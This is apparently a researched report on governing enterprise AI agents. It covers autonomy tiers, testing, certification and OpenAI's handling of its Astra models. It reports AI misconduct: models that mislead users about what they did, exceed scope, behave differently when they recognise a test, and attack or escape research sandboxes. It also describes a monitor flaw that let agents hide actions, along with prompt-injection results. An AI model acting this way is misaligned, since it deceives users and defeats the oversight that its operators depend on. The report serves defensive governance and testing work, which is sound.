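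*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested newer models that controlled physical devices. Attacks succeeded in 72% to 94% of episodes, and no model refused a task or asked for confirmation. With GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 72.22% at low reasoning effort, 75.00% at medium and 94.29% at high. The paper's explanation is that a more capable agent is more likely to complete a harmful task. These percentages would be consistent with only about 35 episodes per setting. If so, low and medium effort differ by a single episode, though the rise at high effort is harder to attribute to chance.

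In the joint exercise by government institutes, agents passed only about 40% of the safety tests in English, and their safeguards were slightly weaker in the other languages. The dataset was small, but a retailer that answers complaints in several languages should test its agent in each of them.

These results range from under 1% to over 90%, mainly because the studies tested different things. The competition tested planted instructions that attackers wrote by trial and error, while the study of physical devices also included openly harmful requests from the user. None of these rates can replace a test of the retailer's own agent.

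### Agents that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment. The opposite can also happen, as with the Anthropic model that stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. In either case, test results may not predict how the model will handle live complaints.

The retailer's testers can check for this by preparing two versions of 200 complaints. In one, the customer is called "Test User" and the order number is 12345. In the other, the details look ordinary. If the agent breaks a rule in 2% of the obvious tests and 9% of the realistic ones, the test setting is probably changing its behaviour, and the retailer should disregard the 2% figure. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that the setting has no effect, because the model might recognise both versions as tests.

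Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and compare its test results with its results on a sample of live cases. Neither method is conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the live sample may contain no attacks.

This problem affects tests of the enforcement component much less. The payment system blocks an unapproved refund of $20.01 whether or not the model thinks the complaint is real. Software limits therefore reduce the need to trust an agent's good behaviour under test, at least for the actions they cover.

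### Reliability profiles for agents in finance

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to turn test results into a document others can rely on. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a profile for each deployed agent. Several of the group work at MLCommons, and Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

A profile is a claim that a test can disprove. It states how much the agent does alone, the setting it works in, which types of action it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. In one example, a coding agent may request changes to internal software, but a person must approve each change before it takes effect. The agent may not deploy software or alter access rights. The claim lapses after one month, or earlier if the model, tools or controls change materially.

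The evidence behind a profile has three levels, which are separate from the readiness levels of the common scale.

| Profile | Who tests the agent | What the institution can say |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted (level 1) | Nobody; software compiles the claim from documents and settings, and a named owner signs it | "This is what we believe we have deployed" |
| Validated (level 2) | The institution, in its own environment | "No critical control failed under the conditions we tested" |
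| Verified (level 3) | A qualified independent assessor, in the same environment | "Somebody other than us tested it" |

An institution can have a different level of evidence for each of the four parts of the claim, and the headline level is the lowest. If outsiders have verified an agent's actions and controls but the bank tested the other two parts itself, the profile is only Validated. Each profile also has minimum conditions, called floors, and failing any one blocks the profile, however well the agent performs on average.

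Under the profile, an agent counts as working with little supervision if the logs show that staff approve almost everything without reading it. Assessors would look at how long approvals take and how often staff edit or reject a request. They would also test the staff with planted requests, as the retailer can with its clerks. An outside assessor would need the bank's approval logs to do this.

At the independent level, the assessor runs the same testing tool as the bank. This should expose a bank that misreports its results, but a flaw in the tool would mislead both of them. The retailer would do well to ask an assessor to add its own tests. Although the profile's scenarios include hidden instructions in outside material, the profile doesn't certify that an agent's cybersecurity is adequate, so it doesn't replace a red team.

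Nobody has yet reported a trial of these profiles on a real deployment. The paper is a working draft with illustrative examples, including the coding agent and one that sorts alerts about financial crime. Hsu and colleagues plan to first test whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They would not settle who qualifies as an independent assessor until the fourth of five phases, so a bank that calls its agent "Verified" today should explain what it means by the term.

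### Certification by simulation

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes testing agents in simulated cases before they go live. Software uses a structured description of an industry's rules, its measures and the agent's permissions to generate scenarios, such as a transaction just above a bank's reporting threshold. The agent works through the scenarios, another model grades its responses, and the system issues a signed certificate for that exact version of the agent.

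An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is approved for deployment. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and one that passes less than 80% stays out of production. These thresholds are illustrative, and Tuan and Sanyal haven't calibrated them against real incidents.

Tests of the scenario generator used examples from financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare, under US or Vietnamese rules. Three language models each generated 1,800 scenarios. With the first model, the scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, about half the 95% coverage that a certificate is supposed to require. A method based on invented customer types covered 33.1%. The generator's advantage over a plain prompt wasn't statistically significant.

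Tuan and Sanyal also put 25 deliberate faults into agents' instructions. The scenarios detected between 40% and 56% of these faults, depending on which model had written the scenarios. The study found no evidence that its method detects more faults than simpler methods. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate required for approval.

The trial tested how scenarios are generated and graded much more than it tested the certificate. The software that would run the simulations at scale and block uncertified agents is still a proposed design. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, and also designed the rule description and the checklist for measuring coverage. The paper discloses both roles and reports its unfavourable results, but an outside group still needs to repeat the work.

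Simulation can nevertheless find faults that a general red team might miss. In a trial run at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation check flagged a setting that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A tester who knew prompt injection well but knew little about Vietnamese names could easily have overlooked that setting.

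An overall pass rate is a poor basis for approving an agent with dangerous permissions. An agent could pass 950 of 1,000 scenarios and be approved even if all 50 failures were payments to criminals. The floors in Hsu's proposal would prevent this. A company could sensibly use simulation to cover many rules and still refuse to deploy the agent if a critical control fails even once.

### Cost, scarcity and legal duties

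Outside testing is expensive, though neither proposal gives a price. Hsu and colleagues expect the first two kinds of profile to be cheap, and independent verification to cost more. The competition's $40,000 in prizes works out at less than $5 per successful attack, but this excludes the cost of staff, software and running the models. The competition also relied on a few skilled participants, who disproportionately influenced the results.

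Skilled assessors seem to be scarce. One firm, Irregular, was involved in test incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which suggests that the largest developers rely on some of the same outside experts. A smaller company may have to wait for such a firm or accept a less experienced one. A mistake in one firm's methods can also affect many clients.

The retailer can save money by paying outsiders to attack only the payment limits and the access to customer data, while its own staff test the quality of the answers. Automated scanners can handle routine checks. The Singapore Consensus mentions Tencent's open-source scanner, AI-Infra-Guard. Companies that build many agents on one platform could have an outsider verify the platform's limits once, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, and apply the result to every agent on it. However, a single flaw in the platform would then undermine all those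 agents' profiles.

The law requires less outside auditing than the risks might suggest. The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but providers can carry out many of these assessments themselves. Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 and classifies AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, with compliance due by September 2027. Tuan and Sanyal say the law makes verification before deployment mandatory for financial services. A bank there still needs to check whether the verifier must come from outside the bank.

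In April 2026, US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk. Hsu and colleagues argue that this gives banks more flexibility but leaves them unsure what supervisors expect. In China, the industry ministry issued a security warning about the agent OpenClaw, and the research institute CAICT then launched a project to red-team open-source applications.

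Companies can also volunteer for an audit under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Accredited outside auditors examine the company's management system but make no claim about how a particular agent behaves. OpenAI has promised to bring together government institutes, outside evaluators and other laboratories to improve how they run high-risk tests. That could make testing safer, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to an outside audit of any agent.

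The retailer probably has no legal duty to hire an outside assessor for a $20 refund agent. It should still consider hiring one before letting the agent issue refunds without human approval, especially if the agent's account could access many customers' orders. If the retailer can afford only a few days of outside testing, the assessor should test that account and the payment system, where a failure would do the most harm.

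## Raising, lowering and withdrawing a level

An owner sets an agent's first level based on what they know before it starts work. Once the agent handles real cases, the owner can give it more authority, take some back or retire it. The Basware executive writing in TechRadar reports that almost every deployment plan explains how an agent's authority will increase, but very few explain how it will be reduced. This is one vendor's impression, but it is plausible because teams usually write these plans to get approval to launch.

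A rule for changing levels should specify the evidence needed for a promotion, the minimum number of cases or length of time, who signs off on it, and what triggers a demotion. AWS has published a design in which software makes most of these decisions based on a score, while a plan for security teams leaves them to managers.

### AWS's score and tiers

The software in AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions and adjusts its permissions to match. Five measures make up the score:

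- Accuracy (25%): whether the agent completes its tasks correctly.
- Safety (20%): whether it respects its boundaries and uses only permitted tools.
- Consistency (20%): whether it uses its tools in the usual pattern.
- Compliance (20%): whether it reasons before acting and obeys its guardrails.
- Efficiency (15%): whether it avoids needless retries and wasted resources.

The total determines the agent's tier. The last column gives the approximate level on the common scale.

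| Tier | Score | What the agent may do | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible | 1 |
| T2 Supervised | 41 to 70 | Also write, with a person's approval for high-risk actions | 2, or 3 for actions nobody approves |
| T3 Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review | 3 |
| T4 Autonomous | 91 to 100 | "Full access", with an audit afterwards | 4 only if the company keeps other limits |

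Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. Three rules then govern its movement:

1. Promotion is slow. The score must stay above the promotion threshold for the entire window of 50 actions.
2. Demotion is immediate if the safety score falls below a separate minimum, called the safety floor, or if the system detects a prompt injection.
3. Entering a tier takes 5 points more than staying in it. An agent needs 76 to enter T3 but stays there until its score falls to 71, so small changes in the score don't keep moving it up and down.

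A gateway outside the agent enforces the tier. At T1, a rule in the gateway forbids every action that writes, executes or deletes. Promotion removes this rule and demotion restores it. The gateway checks the current tier at each tool call, so a demotion takes effect at the agent's next call. If one agent asks another to act, the lowest tier in the chain applies. The World Economic Forum has a similar rule for agents that call each other.

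### A high total with a low safety score

Suppose the refund agent is at T2 and has these scores for its last 50 actions.

| Measure | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96 | 25% | 24.0 |
| Safety | 60 | 20% | 12.0 |
| Consistency | 92 | 20% | 18.4 |
| Compliance | 90 | 20% | 18.0 |
| Efficiency | 94 | 15% | 14.1 |
| Total | | 100% | 86.5 |

The total is well above 76, so the agent earns promotion to T3 if the score holds for the whole window. The safety score is only 60 because the agent has repeatedly tried to open other customers' orders. The order server blocked each attempt, so the refunds were still accurate.

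AWS requires a safety floor but gives no value for it. If the retailer sets the floor at 80, the agent drops to T1 at once instead of moving up to T3. The system also alerts the staff and restores the last version that passed its release tests.

The floor is essential because safety counts for only a fifth of the total. Without it, an agent with perfect scores on the other four measures and zero for safety would still have 80 points, enough to enter T3. T4 requires 96 points, which an agent can't reach with a safety score below 80. A company that copies the weights but leaves out the floor could therefore label a dangerous agent "Trusted".

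### What a high score can't justify

An agent can earn a high average score on easy tasks while failing most of the hard ones. Suppose 95% of complaints are simple cancellations, which the refund agent decides correctly 99% of the time. The other 5% contain contradictory evidence, and it gets only 40% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 96%. A window of 50 complaints would include only two or three difficult ones, so getting most of them wrong would barely lower the score. The retailer should score the two kinds of complaint separately and promote the agent only for cancellations.

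Fifty actions are also too few. By the arithmetic used for test runs, 50 actions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%. If the system calculates its first score after 50 actions and the score must then hold for another 50, an agent could qualify for promotion after about 100. At 600 refunds a day, that would take only four hours.

AWS also uses the judgement of the people who supervise the agent. If they reject 30% of its proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70. This is sensible, because supervisors know the work, but reviewers tend to approve more as they get tired or used to the task. Fewer rejections would raise the cap, so the agent could move up a level just because the clerks had stopped reading its proposals carefully. The retailer can guard against this by planting harmful refunds in the clerks' queue as a test, and ignoring the rejection rate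 whenever they miss too many.

The injection rule has the opposite weakness, because an outsider may be able to trigger it. The system checks tool calls for known attack phrases. If the refund agent copies a complaint into an order note, a customer who types one of those phrases might get the agent demoted for everybody. For an agent that reads strangers' messages all day, it would be better to set the suspicious complaint aside for a clerk and demote the agent only if it acts on the planted text.

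"Full access" at T4 is the hardest part of the design to defend. AWS warns that full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, and that risk remains for an agent that scores 96. The score also covers only actions the agent has taken. An agent that has paid 10,000 small refunds correctly has no record of changing bank details, so least privilege applies at T4 as much as at T1.

The gateway's rules offer a solution, because a rule that forbids an action overrides any rules that permit it. The retailer can forbid payments into new bank accounts and access to other customers' orders, and keep those rules in place at every promotion. At T4, the agent could then finish its approved workflow without waiting for a person, but would gain no powers outside it.

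AWS offers the weights and tiers as a starting template and reports no trial results. The immediate demotion and the separate safety floor are worth copying. The retailer should set its own thresholds and use a longer window.

### A plan in which searches stay read-only

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a staged plan for agents that help analysts search security logs for signs of an attack. The agent proposes a search based on an approved template and written in Kusto Query Language, which Microsoft's security products use. A separate program, the broker, checks the search against the company's policy and decides whether to run it. An engineering review board reviews the evidence from each stage before managers decide on the next stage.

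| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence | Decision for managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Offline review | Work with invented data only | System design, data boundaries, search templates, policy file | Whether to fund a proof of concept |
| 1 Controlled proof of concept | Propose searches to the broker outside production | Valid searches, blocked unsafe ones, prompt-injection tests | Whether to approve a pilot |
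| 2 Shadow-mode pilot | Search limited real logs, read-only, while analysts oversee it | Audit logs, analysts' ratings, time taken, false alarms, cost | Whether to approve production or restrict the uses |
| 3 Controlled production | Run read-only searches for approved analysts, within a budget | Reliability, cost per search, attempts to bypass the policy, complete records | Whether to expand, continue or roll back |
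| 4 Agent-assisted engineering | Propose changes to templates, rules and tests for people to review | Test results, reviewers' decisions, blocked tools, readiness to roll back | Whether to permit wider use |

In this plan, promoting an agent gives it more real data and more users, but never allows its searches to change anything. The searches stay at level 1 on the common scale from the pilot through production. The coding agents at stage 4 are at level 2 because a person reviews every change they propose. The company would need a separate approval process to let an agent disable an employee's account or disconnect a laptop. Good performance at searching therefore can't qualify an agent to lock people out, whereas under AWS's score it might.

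Staging is still worthwhile for a read-only agent, because the agent can leak data, mislead an analyst or run up a large bill by searching years of logs with no time limit. The review board's stop conditions therefore include excessive privileges, missing audit logs, unstable costs, unresolved privacy concerns and no way to roll back.

De La Cruz and colleagues also limit what each result can prove. In the offline test, at least 95% of the agent's searches must fit the structure of the database, every search must have a time limit, and the broker must block every unsafe request that testers plant. Passing supports a controlled pilot, but showing that the agent helps to catch attackers requires replays of past incidents, simulated attacks and supervised use. The plan is a proposal, and they don't claim to have shown that it works in production.

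A review board is slow, and a company with fifty agents couldn't convene one for every change. A reasonable compromise is to let software lower an agent's level but have people approve each increase, because a mistaken increase could violate the privacy of the retailer's customers, while a mistaken reduction only takes up some of its clerks' time.

### A promotion rule for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer wants to move refunds of up to $20 from level 2, where a clerk approves each one, to level 3. It could write the following rule before the trial starts. The numbers are illustrative.

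| Part of the rule | What the retailer requires |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 3,000 small refunds in a row with no wrong payment, a separate result for difficult complaints, and a passed test of the payment limits |
| Minimum period | Eight weeks, including one major sale and the returns that follow it |
| Fixed conditions | The same model, instructions, tools and policy throughout |
| Signatures | The agent's owner and the person accountable for the risk |
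| First step | Level 3 for 10% of small refunds for two weeks |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if something voids the level |

Someone should check the 3,000 refunds against the order records instead of counting the clerks' approvals, since a clerk may approve a wrong refund without noticing.

The rule should set both a minimum number of cases and a minimum period. An agent that prepares 480 small refunds a day reaches 3,000 in a little over six days, but one quiet week is little evidence of how it will handle the rush after a sale. An agent with only 20 cases a week would need almost three years. Its owner should probably accept that the evidence will never be strong enough, and either leave the agent at level 2 or cap the possible loss at an amount the company can ignore.

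AWS's design doesn't name anyone who must approve a promotion, so a high score can widen an agent's permissions without a person accepting the risk. De La Cruz and colleagues assign final approval for production to the head of security or another executive sponsor. For an agent that issues $20 refunds, the head of customer service is senior enough, as long as someone outside the project also approves.

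Speed should count for little in this decision. TechRadar's contributor points out that an agent can process invoices faster while causing more corrections and disputes with suppliers later. For the refund agent, the retailer should count reopened complaints and refunds that staff had to reverse. These may take weeks to appear, which is another reason for a minimum period.

### Events that void a level

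The evidence for a level applies to one version of the agent, working with particular tools and data under a particular policy. If any of these changes, the evidence may no longer apply.

| Event | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to do until a retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | It may use the same permissions differently | Keep the old version in service and run the new one at level 2 |
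| A new tool or permission | The agent may combine it with tools it already has | Leave it switched off |
| A new source of data | It may contain private details or text from strangers | Keep it out of the live agent's reach |
| An incident or a near miss | A control failed, or someone misjudged the risk | Lower the level at once, then investigate |
| A changed policy | The rules and test cases describe the old policy | Have clerks approve the refunds it affects |

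AWS's release process covers part of this list. Any change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers a new round of tests, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. A new model probably counts as a configuration change. But the tests might not run if the retailer shortens its returns period or if customers can start typing comments into a database field that only staff used before.

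The agent's score can also include actions taken by an earlier version. AWS keeps the score for each agent and doesn't explain whether a new version starts from zero. If the score carries over, then ten actions after a change of model, 40 of the 50 actions in the window are still the old model's. The retailer should reset the count whenever it changes the model.

Engineers can rerun the automatic tests after a minor edit, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt, and save the full process, with its eight weeks of new evidence, for changes to the model, the tools, the data or the policy. If minor edits voided the agent's level, engineers would put off useful corrections. Someone other than the engineer who made the change should decide whether it is minor.

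The response to an incident should match the failure. Under the plan by De La Cruz and colleagues, a coding agent that attempts a prohibited action loses access to the tool, even if the controls blocked the attempt. If analysts start accepting the agent's interpretations without checking the evidence, the company retrains the analysts or restricts the agent's use. The agent hasn't changed, but the human check that justified its permissions has weakened.

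A request may be blocked because the agent misbehaved, because the analyst asked for too much, or because the library lacks a template for a legitimate search. Staff should find the cause before they count the block against the agent, or they may demote it for a gap in their own rules.

### Lowering a level while work continues

When an agent is demoted, people have to take over the decisions. If the refund agent falls from level 3 to level 2, clerks have to approve 480 small refunds a day, which takes 4.8 hours if they do it carefully. If no clerks are free, a manager will be tempted to leave the agent at level 3 until some are. The retailer should decide in advance who will do this work or how long customers can wait, and should practise a demotion before the agent first reaches level 3.

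How far the agent should fall depends on what went wrong:

- If it calculates refunds incorrectly, level 2 is probably enough, because a clerk can compare the amount with the order.
- If it gives false accounts of what it has done, level 2 is safe only if the approval screen takes its facts from the retailer's own records.
- If it opens other customers' orders, approving its payments doesn't help. The retailer should cut off its access to real orders and return it to level 0 until the order server refuses such requests.

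Regaining a level should require a diagnosis, a fix and a new test. A period of good behaviour isn't enough, particularly with a short window like AWS's. An agent that misused a payment tool and fell to T1 could make 50 harmless look-ups in a few hours, and the incident would drop out of its score. It might return to T2 the same day with the fault unfixed. AWS reduces this risk by restoring an earlier version that passed its tests, but that version could have the same fault.

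Withdrawal is the right choice if the owner can't fix the fault, if nobody will take responsibility for the agent, or if its controls cost more than it saves. AWS provides an emergency stop, a single rule that denies every tool call and usually takes effect within seconds. To retire the agent for good, the retailer also has to close its accounts, revoke its credentials, delete its stored notes and keep the logs an investigator might need. Otherwise, the agent's access can remain after the agent is gone, as happened with the pilot Borah describes.

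### Gartner's forecast

In May 2026, Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in production. Gartner analyst Varma attributes these failures to companies treating agents as either locked down or fully trusted.

The stated cause is plausible, because a company with only two settings for an agent has to either ignore a small problem or shut the agent down. But Gartner doesn't explain in the press release how it arrived at 40%, and it sells advice on managing this risk.

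The number also seems high compared with earlier adoption. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June of that year, 75% said their organisations were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some kind of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Companies can only demote autonomous agents they already use, so the forecast would come true only if adoption grew quickly or "autonomous" included agents with much less freedom.

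Even an accurate count of demotions would exaggerate failures if it included cases where a control worked. For example, a retailer's alarm might return an agent to level 2 before any customer loses money. That demotion would not count towards Gartner's forecast, which concerns companies that learned of the gap from an incident.

### How OpenAI restricts its own models

AI developers make a similar decision about who may use a new model, and for what. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

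Astra's higher rating led to tighter limits, while a higher score in AWS's design leads to wider access. The two approaches are compatible because OpenAI rated how much harm the model could do, and AWS rates how well an agent behaves. A company needs to know both before it raises an agent's level.

OpenAI released the model in steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. A much smaller group of "alpha testers" received full access to its cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reports that these testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the companies.

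The next step was to be Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for approved security staff. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) describes two tiers. Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Red provides models for more advanced tasks, such as checking whether a flaw can be exploited. By November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* listed NATO and several European cyber agencies among the users of its cyber models. It doesn't name Astra, so it doesn't show that these users had access to Astra's full functions.

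With these tiers, permission depends on the user as well as the model. The retailer could likewise let its agent pay small refunds to established customers while a clerk still approves refunds for accounts opened this week.

To support the release, OpenAI tested whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was very hard or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards that customers get. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

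#### Pausing and resuming

OpenAI has also withdrawn permissions from models it was still developing. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then reviewed each type of work. Some of it resumed under new controls, but much of the work with Astra was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

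If a company runs many agents on one platform and the platform's isolation fails, the company can't know which agents are affected, so it makes sense to stop them all and return permissions one at a time.

The new controls didn't prevent another failure. In September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

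The decision to resume relied largely on OpenAI's own tests. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. A company should ask outside reviewers to verify its fixes before it restores an agent's level after an incident, because the team that missed the original flaw may also misjudge the repair.

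#### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs by itself. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued some tasks without checking with them, and used outside tools when this could be risky. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the pause in training.

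OpenAI treated honesty and staying within scope as minimum requirements, much as AWS treats its safety floor. A weighted average might well have favoured the new model, since it had improved in several ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard. The refund agent involves the same trade-off, because a version that closes more complaints may do so by asking clerks fewer questions.

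OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the model is more efficient at difficult tasks and produces documents that follow the user's directions more closely. Neither claim shows whether the model asks before using a risky tool. If the refund agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, the retailer should keep that version at level 3, start GPT-6.2 Astra at level 2, and test the new version with complaints that could lead it to exceed its authority.

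## Checking whether a level can be relied on

A retailer that raises its refund agent to level 3 needs to know whether different assessors would give the agent the same level, and whether agents at higher levels have fewer or smaller failures. Naik and colleagues examined maturity, readiness and governance models for agents and found that none reported how often assessors agreed on a level. They measured this for their own model, AgentStripes, in October 2026.

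### How to test a level

The percentage of agreement between assessors can mislead. Suppose two assessors rate 20 agents, and each puts 16 at level 2 and 4 at level 3. They agree on 14 agents, or 70%. But two people who assigned levels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. In this example, kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

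Showing that higher levels go with fewer failures is harder. An owner may give high levels only to agents with easy tasks, which would make the levels look better than they are. A company that monitors its agents closely records more incidents than one that monitors them less, which would make good governance look harmful. A fair study would therefore expose comparable agents to the same faults and attacks, and have people who don't know the agents' levels count the failures.

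Naik and colleagues propose such a study but haven't run it. They would compare agents that fail the model's minimum safety requirements with agents that pass them and have similar total scores. The smallest difference they would consider important is 10 percentage points in how often agents break rules under attack.

### How AgentStripes assigns a level

AgentStripes rates one released version of an agent on 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can go on forever and whether a person can stop it quickly. Each capability gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and a separate evidence credit. Documentation earns 0.50, code or configuration usually 0.70, the developer's own checked runs 0.85, and a published test suite that anyone can rerun 0.95. Tests in the assessor's sandbox, or by a party independent of both developer and assessor, earn 1.00.

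The score combines the two:

score = 100 × Σ (weight × rating/3 × credit) / Σ weight

The weight is 3, 2 or 1, depending on how much harm a weakness could do. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, up to seven. The model then applies gates, which are minimum requirements that a high total can't offset.

| Stripes | Minimum score | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 12.5 | A documented purpose, steps for running the agent, clear tool descriptions and no exposed passwords or keys |
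| 2 | 25 | A rating of at least 2 for every safety capability that applies |
| 3 and 4 | 37.5 and 50 | The developer's runs show the safety behaviours |
| 5 and 6 | 62.5 and 75 | A rerunnable test suite or the assessor's sandbox shows them |
| 7 | 87.5 | Independent testers show them |

The safety capabilities are limits on each run, reporting of failures, separation of untrusted input, control of consequential actions, protection of secrets and, for agents that run code, isolation.

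Three invented ratings for the refund agent illustrate the arithmetic. Its control over payments (weight 3) rates only 1, but the assessor has tested it. Its activity records (weight 2) rate 3, based on the developer's runs, and its documented purpose (weight 1) rates 3, based on documentation. The weighted credits are 1.0, 1.7 and 0.5, so the score is 100 × 3.2 / 6, or 53. That score would earn four stripes, but the weak payment control limits the agent to one.

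To get beyond two stripes, an agent has to pass specific tests. The prompt injection test uses at least 20 attacks that the agent's developer hasn't seen, each repeated at least five times, and the agent fails if any of them triggers a consequential action. Even if an agent passes the minimum 100 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be just below 3%.

### Results for 30 repositories

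Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 popular public repositories of Python agents. Three language-model judges rated each agent from a dossier of at most 90,000 characters of documentation, configuration and code. Nearly all the judges ran Claude Sonnet 5.5. Software checked that the passages they quoted existed and took the median rating. Nobody ran the agents to collect evidence for these levels, so no agent could earn more than two stripes.

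Eighteen agents received a level, 17 at one stripe and one at two. The other 12 were left undecided rather than failed, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. Whenever the judges couldn't rate a capability that a gate required, the material they needed was in the repository but missing from their dossier. They saw a median of 11 files per agent, while the median folder held more than 130. In one case they could see time limits on single commands, but not the file that would set a limit on the whole run.

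A second panel then judged the same dossiers and gave the same level in 27 of 30 cases, with a kappa of 0.79. For 22 repositories, Naik and colleagues could also compare panels that had mostly worked from different dossiers. These gave the same level in only 11 cases, with a kappa of 0.09, about what chance would produce.

When both panels of judges in the second comparison rated a capability, they gave the same rating 84% of the time and almost never differed by more than one point. However, a missing file could leave a gate undecided and change the level. The procedure is therefore fairly repeatable when the evidence is fixed, but an assessor who selects different files may well reach a different level. A retailer that wants comparable results should specify in advance which evidence every assessor must see, including the files that set the payment cap and control access to orders.

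The 27 matches probably overstate the procedure's reliability, because both panels used the same family of models and the same instructions and so could make the same mistakes. No human raters took part. Judges in the first panel also agreed poorly on whether agents separate untrusted input and whether they report failures, both of which matter for an agent that reads complaints.

The minimum requirements affected the levels much more than the weights did. Randomly varying the weights, the evidence credits and a few other settings changed at most one agent's level, while lowering the minimum safety rating from 2 to 1 would have changed 13 of the 30 levels. Naik and colleagues chose that minimum by judgement. They also revised the rules after seeing results from these repositories, so the levels still need to be tested on new repositories.

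One safety requirement was also too easy to meet. An agent could score 2 for separating untrusted input if it passed outside text to the model as data, even though the model can still follow instructions in that text. The next version of AgentStripes will score this at most 1, so the only two-stripe agent could lose a stripe.

Naik and colleagues intend the levels for developers planning improvements, reviewers looking for missing safeguards, and researchers. They advise against using the levels to approve an agent for deployment, certify it, rank it publicly or predict incidents. A retailer could use AgentStripes to discover that its agent has no payment approval step, but a high number of stripes wouldn't justify letting the agent pay refunds on its own.

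### Simulated companies

The largest claimed benefits come from a simulation. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) presents the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which grades companies on five levels across 12 areas of governance. The simulation had 750 runs, an average of 30 for each combination of five business scenarios and five levels. Compared with level 1, simulated companies at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents and a 32.6% higher rate of effective task completion. They also scored 94.3% lower on an index of agent sprawl, the spread of redundant, conflicting or ungoverned agents.

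These figures are weak evidence about real companies, because a simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions. Suppose a programmer assumes that level 1 companies stop 10% of harmful actions and level 5 companies stop 95%. Of 100 harmful actions, 90 get through at level 1 and 5 at level 5. This 94% reduction follows from the assumed percentages, whether or not they match what real companies stop.

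The statistical tests don't solve this problem. Acharya reports differences between all levels that are significant at p < 0.001, but a programmer can make almost any built-in difference significant by adding runs. The differences also exceed two standard deviations, so if results are normally distributed, the average company at one level would do better than about 98% of those at the level below. Real companies are unlikely to differ this sharply. The paper's list of sprawl patterns is more useful, because an assessor can look for duplicate agents, agents without owners and permissions that have grown over time.

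A healthcare model has similar support. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, 2026) simulated health organisations with and without its proposed framework. Only those with the framework reached level 2, and only in 18% to 21% of runs. Prakash calls this preliminary evidence that the model can distinguish between governance conditions, and says the projected benefits apply only under the modelled assumptions.

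### Expert review and coverage of known attacks

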